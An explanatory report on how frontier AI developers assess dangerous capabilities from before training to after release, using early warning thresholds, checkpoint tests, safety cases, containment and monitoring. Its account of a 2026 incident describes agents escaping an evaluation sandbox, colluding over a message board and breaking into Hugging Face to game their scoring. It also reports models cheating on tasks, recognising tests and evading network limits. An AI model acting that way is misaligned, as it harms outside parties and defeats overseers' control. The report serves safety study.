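# Continuous risk analysis of AI models from training to deployment, and the early warning thresholds it watches

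## What are early warning thresholds and continuous risk analysis?

Continuous risk analysis means repeatedly assessing an AI model for dangerous capabilities, from before its training until long after its release. Each time, the developer also judges whether the safeguards around the model are strong enough for what it can do. The analysis applies to the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, and covers a short list of severe harms such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. An early warning threshold is a capability level, set in advance below the dangerous level, at which the developer should start to prepare. It gives warning only if someone tests the model after it passes this threshold and before it reaches the dangerous level.

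A model acquires its abilities in training rather than having them designed one by one, so developers have to measure them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) points out that a company can end up with a model skilled in deception or weapons design without having sought those skills.

### The stages of a model's life

Before training a model, the developer sets aside computing power, decides how large the training run will be and tests ideas in preliminary experiments. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapts methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, says most of the safety work can also happen at this stage. It gives two reasons for starting early: strong protection against theft takes a long time to build, and the team is not yet under pressure from a release date. The developer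 can use scaling laws (formulas, fitted to earlier models, that relate computation to performance) to estimate which danger levels the new model will probably reach, but only tests on the model itself can confirm the estimate.

The next step is pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. During pre-training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can test any of them. Post-training then turns the pre-trained model into an assistant or an agent, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. The developer may repeat post-training many times on the same pre-trained model.

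A company's own staff often use a model before the public does. This internal deployment can matter as much as release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs models from the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has a separate category for high-risk internal uses, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. Release to outsiders may start with a few trusted testers and widen from there.

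A model's abilities can change after release. The developer may train it further or connect it to new tools. Users find better ways of prompting it, and programmers write scaffolding, software that lets the model plan and act over many steps. Campos and colleagues count such changes as "post-training enhancements", which can make a model more capable without additional training. Google treats all checkpoints and versions as one model if their basic abilities stem mainly from the same original training run, so two versions under one name can differ considerably in what they can do.

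### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm. Researchers use alignment evaluations to test whether the model would be inclined to do it.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes several ways to test whether a model could coach a novice through making a biological weapon. In the ideal test, which nobody could run, determined people without expertise would get basic equipment and the model, and would try to make and release the weapon, while a control group tried the same with only search engines and textbooks. Researchers can approximate this in a laboratory with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future AI over a chat channel, see where participants get stuck, and turn the transcripts into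 quick automated questions. For example, the model might have to diagnose a problem from a photograph of a participant's work in progress. The cheapest test is a plain exam in biology and chemistry.

The examination is much easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on it would probably be a poor adviser to a weapon-maker, but one that does well would not necessarily be a good adviser. Such tests can rule out danger while models are weak, but they become less informative as models improve. Developers therefore combine screening tests, which are mostly automated and take little effort to run, with full assessments, which add expert judgement and often trials with human participants.

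Scores can also understate or overstate a model's ability. A model may fail because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools (drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation). Or it may pass because its training data contained similar problems with their answers.

### From a test score to a risk

The risk from a model that does well even on the hard tests still depends on who can use it, in what setting, and what obstacles they face. If its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) are kept in a guarded data centre and only a few vetted researchers have access, a terrorist gains little. If the public can use it through an app, the risk depends largely on how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests and how quickly the company notices attempts to get round the refusals. Anyone who holds the weights may be able to train the refusals away, as Karnofsky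 noted, so theft or open publication of the weights can raise the risk further.

Risk modelling lets developers check this reasoning. Campos and colleagues propose that developers split each path to harm into steps and estimate the probability of each step with help from experts. In one of their examples, a criminal group tries to get malware into an S&P 500 company. Experts would decide which hacking task a model must be able to perform to raise the group's chance of success by ten percentage points. Developers could then link a model's results on a test built from such tasks to real-world risk, which they can't do with an ordinary benchmark score.

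Google's considerations include the scale of the release, the record of past misuse, how well the safeguards hold up under attack, and what other companies' models can already do. If a rival's model is as capable and less well guarded, Google may judge that its own adds little risk. This argument is sound for a single release, but if every company uses it, the total risk can climb while each addition looks small.

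Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is correspondingly broad. Its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers threat models, capability tests, outside testing and the possibility that the model underperforms on purpose. A later chapter covers attempts to break the safeguards.

### Thresholds, the buffer and the if-then rule

The critical threshold is the capability level at which a model could contribute to severe harm without safeguards. Google calls these thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". It sets each one by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them. For biological and similar weapons, a model reaches the level when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world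 without generative AI.

The early warning threshold is set below the critical threshold. Crossing it signals that the model, or its successor, may soon reach the critical one, perhaps before the next full assessment. Google calls it an "alert threshold", and Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, calls it a "yellow line". The gap between the two thresholds, called the safety buffer, has to cover both the progress a model can make between assessments and the time the company needs to get safeguards working. One reason to have this buffer, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is that dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

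Google's newest framework also contains "Tracked Capability Levels", which mark the point where a model could cause significant but less than severe harm. They lie below the critical levels, as early warnings do, but they are thresholds in their own right, with their own safeguards.

A threshold has a rule attached to it, which Campos and colleagues state in terms of two measurements. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the danger, most often a score on a capability test. A *key control indicator* is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of attempts to bypass them that fail. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a matching level.

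The matching level follows from how much risk is tolerable. Write *k* for measured capability, *c* for measured strength of safeguards and *R(k, c)* for the risk that remains. *R* rises with *k* and falls with *c*, and the developer needs *R(k, c)* ≤ *T*, where *T* is the risk tolerance, such as a specified chance per year of a specified amount of damage. Choosing any two of *k*, *c* and *T* fixes the third. In aviation the regulator chooses *T*, and American rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly stated such a figure. They also observed that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so *c* is often fixed and the developer can only limit *k*.

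One illustration, with invented numbers, uses Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions. If a model solves 60% of the tasks, the company must protect the model's weights against theft to the standard of security level 3. This is meant to keep the chance of about $500 million in economic damage under 1% a year.

If the company also sets an early warning threshold at 45%, a checkpoint that scores 38% in January triggers nothing. In April the next one scores 47%. By the company's own standard this model is not yet dangerous, and work on it can continue. But the company now has to start building level 3 security, which may take months, and should test the following checkpoints sooner than planned. If the security is ready when a later model scores 60%, the company has kept its rule; otherwise, development stops until it is ready. Without the early warning, the company would not have learned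 that it needed the new security until the security was already overdue.

Frameworks differ on what must happen when a model reaches an early warning threshold. Karnofsky describes a stricter arrangement, in which safeguards are required once tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near. Under Google's rules, the company analyzes a model that reaches an alert threshold and then makes a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but Google may move the threshold instead if it finds the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. Some freedom of this kind is hard to avoid because the first threshold may be badly placed, but it leaves the company to decide whether its own warning was false.

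The percentages are also harder to use in practice than they look. Campos and colleagues concede that linking test scores to quantities of real-world harm "remains challenging". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot currently specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed. Anthropic instead asks for a strong overall argument that the risk is low. This approach suits a fast-moving field, but outsiders can check a score against a threshold more easily than they can assess an argument.

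### What "continuous" means in practice

Campos and colleagues argue that an AI model can pose risks while it is still in training, unlike an aircraft, which becomes dangerous when it flies. Evaluation is therefore "not a one-off affair" and has to continue through training and use. They want developers to set a testing frequency, measured in both calendar time and growth of effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms). "Continuous" therefore means repeated assessment at set points, with monitoring in between.

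Developers don't run a full assessment on every checkpoint, mainly because it takes too long. A laboratory trial with human participants involves recruiting and supervising people over weeks or months, and the developer may have produced several new checkpoints before the results are in. Developers therefore run lighter checks between full assessments. After a round of post-training, Google compares the new version's general abilities with those of the last fully assessed version, and may rerun automated parts of its tests for dangerous capabilities. If the change is large enough, Google runs a new full assessment.

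After release, developers can also gather evidence from outside the test suite. They can search usage logs for misuse, count how many conversations per month get past the safeguards, and follow reports of real attacks. Campos and colleagues add external signals, such as growing use of language models by criminals. The safeguards need the same attention as the model, since users may discover new ways to get past a filter that used to work.

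### Where the idea came from

Shevlane and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, set out much of the scheme in May 2023. They proposed that developers study weaker models for early warning signs before starting a large training run, test at regular intervals during the run, and keep evaluating after release. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* highlights the company's promise to pause scaling models, or delay their release, whenever its safety procedures fall behind. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework the same year, sorting capabilities into levels from "low" to "critical".

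A week after Anthropic published its policy, the evaluation group METR, then named ARC Evals, explained the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It said a good policy needs procedures for "promptly catching early warning signs". METR also described a problem the field still has. It warned that tests sensitive enough to catch every real warning sign may constantly raise false alarms, and that nobody could promise tests that avoid both false alarms and missed warnings.

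The phrase "early warning evaluations" entered company policy on 17 May 2024, when Google DeepMind announced its framework. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, promised to run these tests "frequently enough that we have notice before that threshold is reached". Under Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model "passes" an early warning evaluation when it might reach a critical level before the next round of tests, so the warning threshold depends on how often the tests are run.

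Four days later the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai, had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul. In the text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies voluntarily commit to assessing risks across a model's life, setting thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and monitoring how close a model is to those thresholds.

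The frameworks have since changed several times. Google issued version 3.1 in April 2026, and it was still the newest edition in September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic made a deeper change in February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following the recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. The voluntary frameworks have also become a basis for law in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

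## Why is one assessment at release not enough?

Release is the obvious moment to assess a model. By then the developer has finished training it, knows who will use it and for what, and is about to extend access from its own staff to the public. Google promises a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new model's first external deployment.

Critics of relying on a single assessment at release make four arguments. First, harm can happen before release. Second, safeguards take time to build, so a warning at release comes late. Third, by then the company's money and schedules depend on a good result. Fourth, the model and its surroundings keep changing after release. The evidence is much stronger for some of these arguments than for others, and how far each one holds depends on the kind of risk.

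### Harm before release

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) warned that merely developing a high-risk system could lead to harm if the system leaked, was stolen, or did damage during internal deployment. In July 2026 an unreleased model did such damage. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on several models when AI agents built on them got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model for internal use only. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the main model as a prototype not intended for release, so an assessment at release would never have covered it.

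The first signs appeared during training in May, when agents began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, although OpenAI had set them up to work alone. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and at about that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

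The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day. By then the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. This damaged another company, but the damage was far below the severe harm that critical thresholds describe.

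OpenAI let outside researchers spend six days on its premises examining what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of these agents faced tasks with no solution and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Their main aim at Hugging Face seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but they took part anyway. They gained nothing from the attack because OpenAI's scoring did not include the check they were trying to get around.

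The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and they relied heavily on other AI models to read the transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions of how well the safeguards had worked and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The evidence on both comes mainly from OpenAI.

OpenAI has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Before July, the company ran them on many of its large training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

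OpenAI had decided how closely to watch the model based on an estimate of its ability, and the estimate was too low. If OpenAI had made a better estimate in June and had a rule tying monitoring to the result, the monitors might have been in place before the July runs. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That figure may overstate the warning time, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its review.

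The same review found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model. Training rewarded some of the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to try similar things in July. Someone measuring these rates during the run could have seen them rise.

An assessment of the finished product might also have been reassuring. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same hacking evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. Customers get the model with those protections, but the agents in July ran without them because the evaluation was meant to measure the models' full capabilities.

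Too little testing was only part of the problem. OpenAI was testing the model when the break-in happened, and its staff had seen warning signs in May and June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what those signs meant. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. Without such rules, an earlier assessment might have produced another warning that nobody acted on.

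Other companies have had similar trouble. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that Anthropic has reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but AISI has three years' experience of testing advanced models.

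A month later, British members of parliament reached a similar view. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak controls on training, containment and internal use before release among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that the model OpenAI blames never went on the market, so Europe's rules may also leave a gap by not covering it.

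An unreleased model can also cause harm if it is stolen, though the argument for this rests more on reasoning than on cases. Weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist. The July incident suggests that a research network can be easier to penetrate than its owner believes, since the agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters before the company stopped them. A skilled human intruder with that access might look for model weights next.

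### Safeguards take time to build

Suppose a model passes a critical threshold in March, but the company doesn't test it until August, a month before the planned release, and then needs four months to build the safeguards. If the only danger is misuse by customers, the company can postpone the release to December. It loses three months of sales, but no customer has access in the meantime. If the danger is theft, the weights have too little protection from March to December, and postponing the release doesn't shorten those nine months.

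If a danger begins only with public access, finding it late is therefore mainly a commercial problem, provided the company actually delays the release. But a model can be stolen or do harm inside the company before release, so finding those dangers late is a safety problem.

Four months is an invented figure, but two organisations have recently shown how long even urgent work can take. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. Five weeks later, some of its research work was slowly resuming under new controls, other work still needed upgrades, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in a hacking evaluation took sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. The institute reported this in August and paused its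 riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, after several teams had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

Both organisations were repairing internal research systems after a failure, which is different from preparing a public product. But even with staff, money and a strong reason to hurry, they needed weeks or months for the repairs.

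Some of the delay comes from not knowing in advance what to build. Google says it cannot always foresee which safeguards will suit models more capable than today's, so it may choose specific measures only when a model reaches the threshold. If Google first learns from an assessment at release that a model has done so, part of the design work starts only then.

### Pressure at the release date

An unfavourable result shortly before a launch can be very expensive, because the company may have promised the model to customers and a competitor may be about to release its own. Assessors are more likely to interpret doubtful evidence generously than to falsify results. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", which leaves room for generous interpretations. It also wants its safeguards to balance safety with innovation, and its own governance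 bodies decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

There is little direct evidence that release dates have distorted assessment results. Fortune (2025) reported criticism from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who argued that a new OpenAI post on safety favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This is one critic's reading of a blog post, and it concerns the burden of proof rather than any particular test. OpenAI has since acted on less certain evidence in at least one case. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, cites preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, may have reached a critical threshold as one of two reasons for strengthening safeguards and slowing the company's work.

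Outside assessors face a different kind of pressure. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in after future incidents. These concerns influenced some of their drafting and redaction choices, though they stand by the report's conclusions. Few assessors are this open about such concerns, which probably apply to anyone who tests a model at its maker's invitation.

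Assessing earlier only partly relieves commercial pressure, because a company in the middle of a training run has already reserved computing power and has researchers waiting for results. OpenAI says its summer pause brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research". If pressure is the main worry, setting the thresholds and their consequences before anyone knows the test results may help more than adding another test. The argument from pressure is plausible, but it has the weakest evidence of the four.

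### What changes after release

An assessment describes a model with the tools and surroundings it has at the time, and a change in tools alone can change the results. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* reports the institute's finding that better access to tools consistently raised models' scores on hacking tests.

Other companies' models can also make an assessment outdated. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The two were GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

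A risk assessment can become outdated when rival models change, because developers take those models into account when they judge their own. Suppose a company decides in January that its model needs strict safeguards because nothing comparable is available. By July, attackers may be able to download a model of similar ability and remove its protections. The company's model then adds less risk than it did, but the defenders of hospitals and power grids have more to prepare for. Another company might justify releasing a model on the grounds that a rival's is equally capable and less well guarded. That justification no longer holds if the rival improves its safeguards.

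A developer's options for responding to such changes depend on how it released the model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model, so a new assessment six months after release is useful. If it has published the weights, it can do none of this for copies already in circulation, and its last assessment before publication has to allow for every later improvement in tools and technique. For open models, then, the prospect of later changes is mostly a reason to set a stricter standard before release.

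### The case for waiting until release

Google's rules on misuse, which cover biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, rely on the fact that the public cannot misuse a model it has no access to. When a model reaches a critical threshold in one of these areas, Google requires deployment safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and watching accounts for abuse, but only for external deployment. Internal use and further development can continue without them. Google judges that its background checks and access restrictions are enough to address the risk of misuse by employees.

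For biological weapons this reasoning is largely sound. Google's threshold concerns people with low to medium resources who would gain from a model's help, and an AI company can keep such people away from an unreleased model fairly easily. But this depends on the weights not being stolen, and Google accounts for that by leaving protection against theft out of its exemption for internal use. It recommends the same security level for all three kinds of misuse, including extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It reasons that the people who would gain most from biological help are unlikely to be highly capable thieves. It concedes that well-resourced states might want a model for its hacking ability, but it believes stronger security would harm innovation too much.

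This security rule weakens the case for a single assessment at release, even for misuse. A company that plans to strengthen protection of a model's weights when the model reaches a threshold has to know when that happens. If it waits until just before release to check, the stronger protection may come months after the model reached the threshold.

Another objection is that unfinished models are hard to judge. A checkpoint from the middle of training may follow instructions too poorly to attempt a long task, so testers learn little about the finished model from its failure. Testers may also not know yet how the company will use the finished model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, says that developers choose their methods partly based on how they expect to deploy the model. Early assessments will therefore be rougher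 than late ones. But if an unfinished model can already do something dangerous, the finished one probably can too. The unfinished model is also the right one to examine for the risk of damage during training itself, because it is the one running at that point.

Continuous risk analysis takes considerable computing power and money. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed for the work it covers, according to Constantin. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to investigate a single incident. Tests of hacking ability are also risky, since both OpenAI's agents and AISI's did their damage during such tests. A company that tests more often without better containment gives its models more opportunities to cause an accident. This is a good reason not to run the most dangerous tests on every checkpoint, and to have monitors in place before any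 of them begins.

The argument from public access fails for risks that arise inside the company. A model reaches one of Google's critical thresholds for AI research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has sped up substantially from historical rates as a result. Google's own researchers could bring a model to that point without releasing it. The argument also fails for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. For both risks, Google extends its deployment safeguards to high-risk internal uses. Once a model is good enough at evading basic oversight, Google also carries out periodic risk assessments that take internal use into account.

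Even these broader rules exempt "further development" from the deployment safeguards. A research prototype undergoing a capability test, like the one that broke into Hugging Face, would seem to fall under that exemption, although Google says it also applies some protections during training and development. Google's framework also treats hacking ability as a misuse risk, which depends on a person with bad intentions, but nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026.

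## At which points in a model's life is its risk assessed?

An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three AI companies' policies and found that they typically scheduled evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Some developers have since added checks during training and before their own staff start using a model. At later points, a company can measure more but change less. Before training, it can cancel the run or move it to a better-guarded data centre, but it has no model to test. A week before release, it can test nearly everything, but the weights have already existed for months.

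*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends assigning a model to a risk tier repeatedly, from before pre-training until after release. A risk tier is a category of expected harm with safeguards that the developer must apply. The memo grew out of a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, academia and civil society.

### Before training

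Before training, the developer relies on forecasts. It trains a series of small models, measures how well each one predicts text, and fits a scaling law to the results. A common form is *L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)*, where *C* is the computation used in training, *L* is the model's average error in predicting text, and *E*, *A* and *α* are constants estimated from the small models. Putting the planned computation into the formula gives the large model's expected error. The developer must then estimate what a model with that error could do in hacking or virology. This estimate is much rougher, because two models with the same average error can differ on a dangerous task if one of them saw more relevant data.

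Caputo and colleagues consider forecasts based on computation, data and model design reasonable for most high-risk models. They are less confident in these forecasts for models specialised in dual-use fields such as biology, and for reasoning models, whose performance also depends on how much computation they use while answering.

The developer uses the forecast to assign the planned model to a preliminary tier. Some safeguards have to be ready at once, above all protection of the weights against theft during pre-training. Others, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, come later, but the developer can start preparing them. One reason to plan security around the upper end of the forecast is that an underestimate leaves the weights with too little protection until a test on a checkpoint reveals the mistake, while an overestimate means the company pays for security earlier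 than necessary.

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 2023, promised to forecast how risks would develop so that the company would have "lead times on safety and security measures". It also allowed further development only of models whose risk, after safeguards, was "high" or below. But a forecast of a model's abilities gives very little information about its behaviour, such as whether the finished model will cheat on its tasks or try to get around its overseers.

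### During pre-training

Once pre-training has begun, the developer can check its forecast against saved checkpoints. Suppose the developer expected the model to solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks halfway through the run, and the checkpoint solves 30%. Even if a model at that level is harmless, the developer should raise its estimate for the finished model and may want stronger security before continuing the run. Caputo and colleagues recommend using checkpoint tests in this way, and wrote in June 2025 that such testing was already common among the leading companies.

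Testing a checkpoint gives only a rough idea of what the finished model will be able to do. Testers also learn little about the model's refusals or its behavior as an agent, because the training that shapes both comes later.

Google says it runs its risk management process "as appropriate" on various checkpoints throughout development. Under this wording, Google can test during pre-training but doesn't have to test any particular checkpoint.

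Caputo and colleagues want the model tested again at the end of pre-training, on both its general abilities and those in sensitive fields. The developer combines the results with what it knows about the planned post-training and likely attackers. It can then judge whether the safeguards it is preparing will be enough, while there is still time to change them.

### Starting and continuing reinforcement learning

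A model may run programs, search for information and work alongside other agents during reinforcement learning, so it can do damage during training. A long run can also change the model so much that an approval given at the start may no longer be justified a few weeks later.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument about a system's risk, backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because new complexity appears at each level of capability.

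A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the guidelines in detail. They apply to starting a run as well as continuing one, and the documentation has to cover three parts of the work:

- **Alignment training.** Staff and automated tools review the training data, and the team adjusts the programs that grade the model's answers. AI agents look for faulty tasks in which a model could get a high score by cheating, and repair them. The team also tracks "meta-gaming", in which a model recognises that it is in a test and changes its behaviour accordingly.
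- **Containment.** The company secures both the isolated environment (the sandbox) in which the model works and the research infrastructure underneath it, and keeps attacking both to find weaknesses. It stores records of what agents did in training, evaluations and internal use in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** The monitors should catch as many instances as possible of the known kinds of misbehaviour. Priority alerts have a deadline, and if nobody acknowledges one in time, the run pauses automatically.

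The automatic pause would not by itself have prevented the July break-in, because staff did respond to the security alert on 27 June and advised that the run did not need to stop. The approval procedure is more relevant to errors of this kind. After the training team finishes its documentation, another team member writes a dissent report on weaknesses in the argument, with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must reply before the documents go to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of these leaders can veto the run.

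Individual vetoes make it easier to stop a run than a majority vote would, and harder for one reviewer to assume that the others have checked the details. But all these reviewers work for the company, and some are responsible for the research that a veto would delay. OpenAI partly addresses this by making the senior leader in charge of a run personally accountable for the safety argument and for the response to incidents, and by counting this in performance reviews. Its internal oversight bodies can also read the documents, and auditors are to get enough access to check them. If a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines a safety argument, the company needs a plan ready for pausing every run that relied on that argument. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

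Some critics of safety cases want more caution. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against schemes in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it fails. Westover objects that such schemes may act too late, because they call for a halt only when danger is close, and that they ignore harms that don't depend on deployment, such as the theft of research ideas. Westover also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and expects the arguments to rest on unprincipled judgements and commercial pressure to determine the outcome in doubtful cases.

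OpenAI's guidelines partly avoid the problem of timing because they apply during training, long before deployment. Making a compelling case is still difficult, as OpenAI partly concedes. A dissent report can expose a weak argument, but the reviewers must decide how much weakness to tolerate, and the guidelines set no numerical threshold. For now, the documentation is probably most useful for narrower questions that staff can check, such as whether the sandbox has withstood attack and whether someone is watching the alerts.

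While its largest planned run was on hold in August, OpenAI also trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale to study their behaviour, check its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment before going ahead. Like the forecasts made before pre-training, this uses small runs as evidence about a large one, but it is less reliable. A company can extrapolate prediction error with a fitted curve, but it has no equally well-tested formula for how cheating or attempts to escape change with scale.

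Seven weeks after the guidelines, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's whole process from training to release. It divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model can move to the next stage, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review, according to the Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, may examine the decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

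In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, since it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access, behind a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary around the whole computing cluster. It tests this containment by having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. These tests can't prove that no holes remain, and a later model may find one that today's models miss.

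One incident shows how these checks work. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task during training sent questions to an outside chatbot. It had found a misconfiguration in DNS, which translates internet names into addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added blocks in two independent layers.

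OpenAI responded much faster in September than in July, when it took days to notice suspicious activity after agents entered Hugging Face. Detection was no longer the slowest part. OpenAI now has a central system, Control Room, that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but it doesn't shorten the time people need to decide to give that order.

### At the end of post-training

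After post-training, the developer has the model it intends to use, so it can now test dangerous capabilities with suitable tools and test the safeguards it has trained into the model. Google, for example, considers how often a model refuses dangerous requests and how well the refusals withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. The developer has to keep the capability results separate from the safeguard results. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will score low on a biology test, but that score doesn't show what an attacker could get from it after removing the refusals.

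Assessing risk after post-training is difficult because a developer may finish post-training many times. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. To keep up, it built a growing set of automated tests and kept its expert-led "deep dives". A company that uses both has to choose which versions get a deep dive.

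Alignment is harder to measure than ability, even in a finished model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and adversarial audits. It discusses whether results from the fixed tests carry over to real use and whether models recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, a good result at the end of post-training may be a poor guide to its behaviour a month later.

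The result determines whether the model needs more safeguards or can be used more widely. Caputo and colleagues stress that developers should repeat the evaluation after adding safeguards, because post-training produces many of them, including refusals.

### Before internal deployment

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticised evaluating models mainly before release. METR asked companies to publish how they decide on scaling up and how they limit risks from development and internal use. It also wanted stronger whistleblower protections so that outsiders could trust companies to follow their own policies.

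In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI had introduced "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment" for Astra. The company also began monitoring everything Astra did, including its chain of thought.

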